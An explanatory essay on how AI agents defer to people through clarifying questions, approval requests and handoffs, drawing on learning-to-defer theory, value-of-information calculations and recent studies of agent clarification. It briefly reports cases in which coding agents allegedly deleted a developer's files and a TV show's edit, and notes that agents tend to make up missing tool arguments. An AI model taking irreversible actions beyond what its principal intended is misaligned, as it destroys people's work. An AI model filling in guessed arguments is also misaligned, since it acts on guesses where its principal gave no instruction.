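# Clarifying questions, approval requests and full handoff as different ways for an AI agent to defer

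## The defer-or-act rule and the three moves it groups together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent defers whenever it involves a human before continuing a task. It can do this by asking a clarifying question about what the principal wants, requesting approval for a particular step, or handing the task to someone else.

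The mathematical theory of deferral began in the 1950s with machines that only sorted inputs into classes. Such a machine could either decide alone or pass the decision on for a fixed penalty. This defer-or-act rule treats a question, an approval request and a handoff as the same action with the same penalty. That simplification was harmless for a machine that read handwritten digits, but it may not be for a system that can erase a disk.

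### Agents, principals and tool calls

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as commands. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a delete function and the path of a folder. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes its next request. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes systems that work this way over many steps, breaking goals into plans, calling tools, retrieving documents and keeping a memory.

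An agent may take instructions from several parties at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources. Where their instructions leave something open, OpenAI expects the agent to fill in the details on its own while controlling real-world side effects.

A wrong answer does little damage until someone relies on it, and the reader has time to doubt it. A tool call takes effect as soon as the program runs it, and the effect may be easy to undo, as with renaming a file, or permanent, as with deleting one. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had destroyed a developer's work at that speed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server. Lin and colleagues write that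 all statistical methods make mistakes, but agents make them "early, confidently, and irreversibly", before a checker can catch them.

Suppose a principal tells an agent to delete the old Atlas project folder. The agent searches the shared drive and finds two matching folders, atlas-2023 and atlas-archive. The drive has no recycle bin, so deletion is permanent. The storage system also reports that it is partway through some operation, but the agent can't interpret the report or predict what deleting a folder now would do. Each of these facts is a reason to involve a human, but for a different kind of help. The agent needs to know which folder the principal meant, it needs approval for a permanent deletion, and it needs someone with the skill to deal with the storage system.

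Developers already plan for mishaps of this sort. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, lists among the risks of agents an assistant that misreads a task and deletes files. To reduce this risk, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The theory of deferral is meant to specify when asking is appropriate.

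### From abstaining to deferring

C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule for a machine that may decline to answer in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), and worked out the general relation between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In Chow's set-up a classifier receives an input $x$ and has to name its class $y$. A wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. The classifier may also abstain, at a price $c$. If it answers, it does best to name the most probable class, and its expected cost is then its chance of being wrong. So it should abstain when

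$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) > c.$$

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the version of the rule for when some mistakes are worse than others. The left-hand side becomes the smallest expected loss among the possible answers.

If $c = 0.2$, one mistake is penalised as much as five abstentions, and the classifier answers only when its favoured class has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, in the two-class case, it matters only which side of the threshold the probability falls on, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An agent that found the two Atlas folders equally likely would have a 0.5 chance of error, so it would abstain and leave both folders intact. The rule doesn't specify what happens to the request after that.

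It also needs a price, and prices of this kind are hard to come by. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, invite the reader to imagine setting one for an autopilot that disengages itself. Selective prediction does without the price. Let $g(x)$ be 1 when the classifier $f$ answers and 0 when it abstains, and let $\ell$ be the loss from a wrong answer. Two quantities then describe the system, its coverage (the share of inputs that it answers) and its selective risk (the average loss on those answers alone):

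$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

The designer fixes either the error rate or the share of cases answered, and gets the best available value of the other. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and it was right 93.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a target error of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Out of a thousand pictures, that is about 7 mistakes instead of 65, but 214 pictures go unanswered, most of which the classifier would have got right.

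The choice between a penalty for abstaining and a target matters less than it seems. Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed penalty, a cap on selective risk and a minimum coverage all lead to the same strategy of abstaining when the expected loss exceeds some threshold. Requiring 80% coverage therefore implicitly sets a penalty for abstaining.

When a model abstains, someone else still has to decide the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes that person in the model and calls the result learning to defer. The model either predicts or outputs PASS, which hands the prediction to a human who may have information the model lacks. The loss from the human's prediction on that input replaces the fixed penalty for abstaining. For example, a skin-cancer detector might be weak on non-pigmented melanoma. Chow's rule would have it abstain on such cases, but if the doctor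 is even weaker on them, the patient does better with the model's uncertain prediction.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the optimal rule for this arrangement. If $M$ is the expert's answer, $Y$ the truth and $c(x)$ the cost of a query, the system should defer when

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x) \;>\; \Pr(M \neq Y \mid x) + c(x),$$

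that is, when the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the query cost. Suppose that the machine has a 30% chance of error and a query costs 0.05. With an expert who errs 10% of the time, deferral costs 0.15 against 0.30, and the system defers. With an expert who errs 28% of the time on this kind of input, deferral costs 0.33, and the machine should answer, even though a Chow classifier with a price of 0.2 would have kept silent.

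Madras and colleagues proved that abstention, the older rule, is the special case of deferral in which the human's loss is the same on every input. Mao's *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) likewise treats abstention as deferral to a single expert at a constant cost.

The two-way choice is still used for agents. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) lets a small language model either continue or escalate to a stronger model for a one-off penalty, though the model faces this choice again at every step. *PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people, is closer to the Atlas folder case. One of its methods uses a learning-to-defer loss to decide when the robot should ask the human something, with a fixed penalty $c_{\text{ask}}$ for interrupting and a penalty $c_{\text{err}}$ for acting wrongly without asking. The threshold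 for asking is $c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{err}}$. If an error is five times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 0.2, the same number as from Chow's rule. This calculation counts the robot's question as a deferral, though the robot still has to do the job after asking what someone wants.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that deferring ends the machine's part. After a PASS, the human's prediction is the output of the whole system, and in Shaikh's model, escalation is terminal. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) gives the machine the ordinary actions plus one extra option, D, which defers the decision to the human, with no further step after it.

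The rule also assumes that the recipient makes the decision. Mozannar and Sontag build this into their set-up by treating a query to the expert as deferring the decision. This assumption is separate from the one about endings, because when a manager approves a payment, the manager has decided but the clerk still has to make the payment.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that this makes human and machine "mutually exclusive decision-makers", and give a small example of the accuracy that can be lost. A patient falls into one of four classes, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The machine has one fact, drawn from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor has the other, from talking to the patient. Either of them alone can narrow the four classes to two and must then guess, so each is right half the time. A system that picks the machine for some patients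 and the doctor for others is also right half the time, however well it picks. If the doctor instead tells the machine the missing fact, the machine is right every time. The example is constructed so that what the two parties know doesn't overlap, and real gains will usually be smaller. But the Atlas problem is similar, because the principal knows which folder is meant, the agent can find and delete it, and the principal doesn't need to do the deleting. Some recent extensions of the theory tie asking less closely to deciding. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), for example, the machine may correct an expert's answer before using it. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), it also chooses what information the expert receives.

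The last assumption is that a single number, $c(x)$, covers the cost of involving a human. It can vary with the input, but each input has only one cost because the rule has only one way to defer.

### Information, permission and control

What separates the three moves is the thing that passes between human and agent.

An agent that asks a clarifying question gets information from the principal but keeps control of the task throughout. For example, it might ask whether the principal means atlas-2023 or atlas-archive. The principal says which, and the agent decides what to do next.

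In an approval request, the agent asks for permission. It names one action, such as permanently deleting the folder atlas-2023, and may not take it unless the principal says yes. The reply changes the agent's authority, meaning what the principal has permitted it to do, even if it adds nothing to what the agent knows or is able to do. An agent may be sure which folder the principal meant and still lack the authority to delete it permanently, for instance because the principal assumed that a deleted folder could be restored.

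In a handoff, the agent passes control to a human, who then decides and acts, either for a while or until the task ends. That person need not be the principal. If a storage system is in an unreadable state, for example, the sensible recipient is whoever administers it.

The three moves are easier to tell apart by what happens if nobody replies than by how the message is worded. "Should I delete atlas-2023?" could be a question about which folder the principal meant or a request for permission to erase it. If a clarifying question goes unanswered, the agent still has the task and may proceed on its best guess, within the limits of its authority. If an approval request goes unanswered, the step stays blocked. After a handoff, someone else has the task and has to deal with the lack of a reply. One reply can both supply a fact and give permission, as in "the 2023 one, go ahead."

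Refusal and lookup resemble the three moves but don't belong with them. An agent that refuses stops work and passes the task to nobody, so refusal is the act closest to Chow's abstention. In a lookup, the agent runs a read-only search for a missing fact without involving a human. For example, it could open both folders and compare the dates of the last edits. A lookup often takes the least effort, but Lin and colleagues note that retrieval cannot resolve an instruction that leaves the user's intent open. The agent could learn which folder is older and still not know which one the principal meant.

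Telling the principal afterwards is different again, because the principal can no longer prevent the action. That may be good enough for a renamed folder, but a permanent deletion can't be undone. A message such as "I will delete atlas-2023 in ten minutes unless you object" is advance notice, which falls between a report afterwards and an approval request. The principal has a chance to stop the deletion, but the agent treats silence as consent.

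### Where each move departs from the rule

Set against the assumptions of the defer-or-act rule, the moves come out as follows.

| Move | Does the machine's part end? | Who makes the decision? | What the cost consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | No, the agent continues with the answer | The agent | A little of the principal's attention |
| Approval request | No, after a yes the agent carries out the step | The human, on the one step proposed | Reading the proposal, and a wait each time |
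| Handoff | Yes, for a while or for good | The recipient | The recipient's work, plus the effort of picking up a half-finished task |

A clarifying question breaks both the assumption that the machine's part is over and the assumption that the recipient decides, since the agent keeps working and deciding. An approval request clearly breaks only the first. The recipient does decide, but within narrow limits: the principal can veto the deletion of atlas-2023 but cannot choose atlas-archive instead just by saying no. This complicates the formula, because the expert's error rate in learning to defer is that of someone who works out an answer independently, while a reviewer's error rate depends on what the agent proposed and how it described it.

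A handoff satisfies both of those assumptions, and learning to defer describes it better than the other two moves. It fits the assumption about cost less well. A doctor who receives an X-ray has the whole case, but an administrator who receives the Atlas task also receives its history, and the work of taking over depends on how far the agent had got and how much of its progress it passed on.

The assumption that deferring always takes the same amount of time fails more plainly when all the moves are available in the same situation. Suppose repairing a wrong deletion would take the principal 100 minutes, a question takes 1 minute, a handoff takes 30, and either would remove the risk completely. A question is then worth asking whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%, and a handoff is worth making only above 30%. A designer who has to assign a single time to "defer" might choose 10 minutes,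 which puts the threshold at 10%. With a 5% chance of error, the agent deletes, though a question would have saved 4 minutes on average. With a 20% chance, it defers, and if deferring means a handoff, the principal's side spends 30 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 20.

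## What a clarifying question is and when it is worth asking

Real questions often don't remove the risk completely, although the comparison between a one-minute question and a thirty-minute handoff assumed that either would. The principal may not know the answer, or the answer may not change what the agent does next. Either way, the agent has wasted some of the principal's time.

### What counts as a clarifying question

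A clarifying question must leave the agent in control of the task and be about a fact concerning what the principal wants. At least one possible answer must also be one that would change which action is best.

"Do you mean atlas-2023 or atlas-archive?" is a clarifying question because the principal can easily answer it and the answer determines which folder the agent deletes. Suppose the agent instead asks whether the principal wants the folder gone to save space or to tidy the drive. The principal could easily answer, but this isn't a clarifying question because the agent would delete the same folder either way. It would become one if compressing the folder were an acceptable way to save space, because then the answer could change what the agent does.

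An important question can also go to the wrong person. If an agent is about to delete something, it matters a great deal whether the storage system is rebuilding its index. But that is a fact about the machine, not about anyone's wishes, and the principal probably doesn't know it.

Users also can't answer some questions about what they want. For example, most people have never formed a preference about whether an agent should unlink a directory or overwrite its blocks. Asking them would still count as a clarifying question, but the agent would learn nothing if they replied "I don't know". *Asking What Matters* (2026), which is about coding agents, found that users can answer questions about behaviour they can observe, at a suitable technical depth, but struggle with questions about a program's internal state. In the directory example, the agent would do better to ask whether anyone might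 need the files back.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is a concept from the decision theory of the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let $\theta$ be what the principal wants, $b(\theta)$ the probability that the agent gives to each possibility, and $U(\theta, a)$ the worth of action $a$ if $\theta$ is true. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

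$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If it asks question $q$ and hears answer $y$, its probabilities change to $b_y$, and it can choose again. The value of the question is the average worth of that later choice minus the worth of the best choice now:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking.

In the Atlas case, suppose deleting the right folder is worth 10, deleting the wrong one is worth -100, and leaving both alone is worth 0. The agent thinks the principal probably means atlas-2023.

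| Confidence in atlas-2023 | Worth of deleting it now | Worth of the best choice now | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −45 | 0 | 10 |
| 70% | −23 | 0 | 10 |
| 90% | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 99.5% | 9.45 | 9.45 | 0.55 |

At 70% confidence, deletion is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 100 = -23$, so the best choice without asking is to leave both folders alone. A perfect answer lets the agent delete the right one for a gain of 10. The answer is worth 10 and not 33, because without it the agent would delete nothing and avoid the expected loss of 23. At 95%, deletion is worth 4.5 without asking, and the answer adds 5.5. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore still ask, unless the downside of asking is greater than 5.5.

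Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and falls to zero as one of them becomes certain. As confidence rises from 50% to 90%, entropy drops by more than half, to 0.47 bits, but the value of the answer stays at 10. Suppose instead that the principal only wants to look at the folder, and that opening the right one is worth 1 and opening the wrong one is worth −0.1. If the two folders are equally likely, opening either is worth 0.45 on average, and a perfect answer adds 0.55. If asking a question is worth −1 before counting the benefit of the answer, the agent should just open one, even though its uncertainty is at the maximum.

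### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that used a rule to decide when to ask the user a question. LookOut ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, it estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on $p$, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. It was first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

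Each option has one utility if the user has the goal and another if not. The expected utility of acting, for example, is

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

and the other two options have formulas of the same shape. Plotted against $p$, each gives a straight line, and the program picks whichever line is highest.

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants help and 1 if not. Asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants help, since it takes a little longer than acting, and 0.8 if not, since it is a minor nuisance. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.29, acting is best when it is above 0.89, and asking is best in between. If the program couldn't ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at 0.63, and would be guessing in many of the cases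 near that threshold.

Both thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the probability required for acting rises. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should step in sooner. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

The Atlas case has no lower threshold. The principal certainly wants one of the two folders deleted, so a perfect answer always leads to a gain of 10. If the question costs 1, asking beats doing nothing at any level of confidence, and deleting at once beats asking only above 99.1%. In LookOut's case the answer was sometimes no, and then the question had bothered the user for nothing. (A yes to LookOut also gave it the go-ahead, which is the business of an approval request.)

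LookOut had one goal to estimate and one question to ask, whereas a language-model agent has to come up with the possible goals, questions and likely answers itself. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model assigns a probability to each candidate goal and considers a set of closed questions. It predicts how the user would reply to each question, updates its probabilities for each predicted reply, and calculates the value of information. It asks the best question if that value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

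Dong and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which naming the right animal out of 100 earned 1 point and naming the right disease out of 15 earned 10. A rule of asking until the model is, say, 90% confident applies the same threshold to both, although the value of information is ten times as high for the disease at the same probabilities. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01 after penalties, against 3.65 for the best hand-tuned rival rule. It matched or beat the hand-tuned rules in 18 of the 20 conditions they tested.

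It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the formula should on average do at least as well as never asking, because it recommends a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. So the model probably overestimated how much it would learn. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

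### Detecting ambiguity

A model can be uncertain because the request is ambiguous or because it lacks the information to answer. A clarifying question helps only with ambiguity. A user who asks "Who won the US Open?" may mean the men's or the women's singles, and can say which. That reply won't help if the model has neither result.

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) try to isolate the ambiguity with a method called INTENT-SIM. The model writes a clarifying question about the request, then answers it ten times as the user, with some randomness. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups measures the ambiguity. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. For the word "trunk" in a sentence to be translated, 60% meant the back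 of a car and 40% meant a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits.

Zhang and Choi measured the chance that INTENT-SIM ranks a request that clarification would fix above one that it wouldn't, so guessing gets 0.5. INTENT-SIM scored between 0.50 and 0.63, which is a weak signal, though it was the best method in four of six combinations of task and model. It was most useful for GPT-3 on question answering, where using it to choose 30% of the requests to clarify gave 49% of the benefit of clarifying all of them. Choosing at random would have given 30%. These were old models (GPT-3 and Llama 2), and newer ones may be better at predicting what users mean. The clarifications were also better than an agent would get in practice, because the model that wrote them could see the possible interpretations.

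The score does not depend on the stakes. A 60–40 split gets 0.97 bits whether the agent is choosing a French word or a folder to delete.

### Choosing what to ask

When agents call tools, much of the ambiguity is in the arguments, such as which folder, date or account to use. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) finds that agents tend to make up missing arguments, and attributes this to training on next-word prediction. It proposes a prompt that tells the agent to ask whenever unclear instructions hinder it.

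Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use the tool's own specification to work out which question would help most. Their SAGE-Agent goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes several candidate tool calls and marks the arguments it can't fill in.
2. Each candidate gets a certainty score, the product of the scores of its arguments. A known argument scores 1, an unknown one with $n$ possible values scores $1/n$, and an unknown one with unlimited values scores close to 0.
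3. If the best candidate is certain enough, the agent executes it. Otherwise the model writes questions, each aimed at particular arguments.
4. The agent computes how much each question would raise the certainty of its best candidate, on average, if the user answered perfectly. It subtracts a penalty for every time it has already asked about the same argument.
5. It asks the question with the highest score and uses the reply to rule out values. When no question scores well enough, it executes its best guess.

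In the Atlas case, two candidates each have a certainty of 0.5. Asking about the folder would raise the best candidate's certainty from 0.5 to 1, so the question is worth 0.5 and the agent asks it.

On ambiguous requests in its developers' own benchmark, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o made 59.7% of the required tool calls with the right arguments and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competitor made 55.7% and asked 2.56 questions. The penalty for repetition accounts for some of the reduction in questions. In a smaller test, it cut the number of questions by 18–27% and changed accuracy by less than three points. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request left nothing out.

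This method also ignores stakes, because it counts a correct call as 1 and any other outcome as 0. Suppose the principal answers the Atlas question with "the old one", which rules out neither folder. With Suri and colleagues' penalty, asking about the folder again scores $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The agent therefore stops asking and permanently deletes the folder it guesses is right, with a 50% chance of being wrong. Using the values in the table above, it would leave both folders alone or ask again.

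Other tasks have no list of arguments to fill in. A request to "write a function to search for an item in a list" doesn't specify whether the function should return the item's position or just whether it is present, or how it should handle duplicates. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a sample of possible solutions and a few candidate questions, then work out which answer each solution implies for each question. The best question divides the solutions most evenly.

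A question with two possible answers reduces entropy most, on average, when it divides equally likely solutions evenly. With eight such solutions, the entropy is 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit. A question that splits them seven and one usually leaves seven candidates, and its average gain is only 0.54 bits. Questions with more possible answers can gain more, but they are harder for the user to answer. In the extreme case, the agent lists all eight solutions and asks the user to choose.

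Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on programming tasks, where each question was a proposed test case for the user to confirm or reject. A correct reference program, rather than a person, supplied the answers. About 44% of GPT-3.5's programs were correct at the start. This rose to 70.8% after four questions chosen in the ordinary way and to 85.6% after four chosen by the new method. They report that the new method's advantage shrinks for stronger models. When the agent instead proposed an input and asked for the right output, the advantage for GPT-4o-mini had almost vanished after four questions on the easier set of tasks, but on the harder set it was 12 points, wider than for GPT-3.5.

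The method needs a lot of computation. In a guessing game with 20 sampled solutions and 5 candidate questions, the model has to answer every question for every solution, so choosing one question takes about 125 calls. When the solutions are programs, the method needs less computation, because the computer can run them to get the answers.

Information gain and value of information can rank questions differently. Suppose that the eight candidate programs split evenly on whether to print dates as day-month or month-day, and that one of the eight overwrites the user's original file. Information gain favors asking about the dates (1 bit against 0.54). Value of information can favor asking about the overwrite, because a wrong date format is quick to fix and the lost file may be unrecoverable. Information gain is a reasonable substitute when all mistakes are about equally harmful, as in a guessing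 game or a programming test. If an agent can delete things, the agent or its designer also has to account for how much harm each mistake would do.

### Training agents to ask

Models seldom ask clarifying questions unless encouraged to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people judged that at least 96% of a sample of vague requests called for a question, but a model with no special prompt asked one in only about 2% of cases. One response is to reward questions during training, which requires a way to score them. *CLAIM* (2026) measures how much each candidate question reduces the entropy of the model's answers, and builds training data from the questions that reduce it most.

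Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to sit beside an agent and decide after each tool call whether to ask the user something. During training they knew the user's true goal $G^*$, a text of $L$ tokens (word fragments). The reward for question $Q$ and answer $A$ in context $x$ is the increase in the model's belief in that goal:

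$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big].$$

If the clarifier asks nothing, its belief stays the same and the reward is 0. A pointless question can score below 0 because it clutters the context and makes the true goal slightly harder to predict, so the clarifier has a reason not to ask one.

Another language model simulated the user. If this simulated user revealed its goal in reply to any question at all, the clarifier could earn the reward just by asking "Can you tell me more?" Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulator that reveals a detail only in reply to a specific, relevant question.

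The clarifier was trained on retail customer-service tasks and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with one. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, but the interaction grew by only 0.3 steps because the answers saved the agent some failed attempts. An untrained clarifier with more than four times as many parameters asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier.

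The gain is modest. The trained clarifier raised one agent's success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%, but even with the user's full goal from the outset, that agent reached only 18.0%. This suggests that most of its failures had causes other than missing information, which even a perfect question couldn't fix.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the reward itself. When Deng and colleagues dropped the second term of the formula and rewarded only the belief after the answer, success fell to 12.8%. This is puzzling because the training compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where the second term is the same for every question and should cancel out. The two versions may have scored silence differently, or the difference may partly be chance.

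Suri and colleagues use a reward that doesn't require knowing the user's goal in full. They multiply the reward for a correct tool call by the agent's certainty, and the reward for correctly deciding to ask by its uncertainty. On a test of whether to call a tool, ask, decline or answer directly, this reward raised a small model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%. A model more than twice the size reached 45.1% with ordinary rewards.

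Neither reward includes a penalty for taking up the user's time. Deng and colleagues' formula gives a positive reward to any question that brings the model closer to the goal, even if the user would rather not have been asked.

### What a question costs

The most obvious drawback of a clarifying question is that it interrupts the user, and how much this matters is hard to quantify. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and call this a first approximation. The fifth question in ten minutes probably annoys people more than the first. Dong and colleagues also point out that questions can touch on private matters, such as medical symptoms, and that users should be free to decline.

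A question can delay the work even when it takes little effort to answer, so its timing can matter as much as its content. A principal who needs ten seconds to type "the 2023 one" may not see the question until the next morning. If the deletion was meant to free up space for an overnight job, the answer comes too late.

Even a small chance of a wrong answer can remove most of a question's value. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave wrong answers and replies of "I don't know" out of their model, but the Atlas example shows the effect of wrong answers. When the agent is 70% sure of atlas-2023, a perfect answer is worth 10. If the principal mixes up the two names one time in ten, the answer is worth only 3.3. A reply of "atlas-2023" raises the agent's confidence to 95%, which is enough to go ahead, but a reply of "atlas-archive" leaves it only 79% sure of that folder, so it deletes nothing. If the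 principal mixes them up one time in five, the answer is worth nothing, because neither reply can lift the agent above the 91% confidence it needs before deletion is better than doing nothing. The agent could make a mix-up less likely by the way it asks, for instance by showing the date and the first few files of each folder.

Asking more questions can also make the agent worse at its task. Deng and colleagues found that success rose with the number of questions allowed, levelled off and then fell, most clearly on the airline tasks. They suspect that long exchanges distract the agent. *Asking What Matters* reports a similar pattern for software tasks. Its clarifier, trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer, matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

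Clarifying questions may also make people less careful about checking an assistant's recommendations. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The recommendations were prepared in advance, and two out of three broke one of the user's stated requirements, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one. People who had answered questions spent less time reading a recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

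They also accepted a faulty recommendation more often when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Answering a question about installation seems to have convinced people that the assistant had taken installation into account.

The extra trust was partly deserved, because the recommendations did follow the preferences people had just given. Acceptance of correct recommendations also rose, from 61% to 76%. But the formula for the value of information assumes that the principal will check the result equally carefully whether or not the assistant asks a question. By Zheng and colleagues' figures, an assistant that asks has to make a quarter fewer mistakes to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same. The participants were judging shopping and travel plans that would not affect them, and people may check more carefully when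 their own files are at risk.

The agent can use an answer more than once, which helps offset these drawbacks. Suppose knowing what the principal means by "Atlas" adds 0.4 to the value of a typical task and asking subtracts 1. The agent shouldn't ask for a single task, but if the name will come up in five tasks, the answer adds 2 and the question is worth asking. LookOut learned for future tasks without asking, by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar and retraining on them.

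To reuse an answer, the agent has to store it along with what it was about. "The 2023 one" settles only which folder the principal meant today. An answer like "Atlas always means the 2023 project" also covers later tasks, so a slightly broader question can be more useful. Stored answers also go out of date. Zhang and Choi note that what people mean by a request depends on the time, the place and the person. Once the principal starts a new Atlas project, the agent will confidently use the wrong folder instead of asking.

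## When in a task to ask, and how well agents judge it

An agent on a long task can also put off a question, since it may find the answer as it works and not need to interrupt anyone. But until it has the answer, it is working from a guess, and if the guess is wrong, the answer may come too late to save much of the work.

### How an answer loses value over time

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what a late answer is worth. They used 84 tasks whose instructions left out something the agent needed. The tasks came from three collections: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real programs). The missing information was of four kinds:

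- the goal, such as the file format the user wants
- an input, such as which folder holds the data
- a constraint, such as a rule that all figures must be in thousands
- context, meaning background knowledge

The agents couldn't ask for it. Instead, the experimenters sent it in a casual message ("By the way, please give me the result in CSV format"). They timed the message by the number of steps the same model needs when its instructions are complete, and sent it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. In two further conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never got it. Each agent made three attempts at a task in each condition and succeeded if any of them worked. With four models, this came to more than 6,000 runs. These are the success rates for goals and inputs in two of the collections:

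| Missing information | Had it from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

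Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task, and that clarifying an input stays useful until about halfway. They also conclude that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking.

The claim about goals fits the MCP-Atlas tasks well. Complete instructions raised the success rate by 0.40, while an answer 10% of the way through the task raised it by 0.38 and an answer at 30% by only 0.10. The claim about inputs is somewhat overstated, because an answer at 30% raised success by only 0.03 out of a possible 0.24. The warning about late answers rests mainly on the success rate of 0.25 for answers about inputs at 90%, against 0.33 with no answer, a difference of about two successes in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers at 70% and 90% still beat no answer for all four kinds of information. On TheAgentCompany,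 agents succeeded less than a third of the time even with complete instructions, so timing made little visible difference. The results support asking early, but they don't show that a late question is usually worse than none.

To explain the decline, Gulati and colleagues use the idea of commitment. They define $C_d(t)$ as the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing item $d$. The agent can't take those actions back, so the value of an answer has an upper limit:

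$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t) \le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1 - C_d(t)\bigr).$$

(This makes more sense if $C_d$ is a share of all the actions in the task. Otherwise, an agent whose first action depended on the goal would count as fully committed after one step.)

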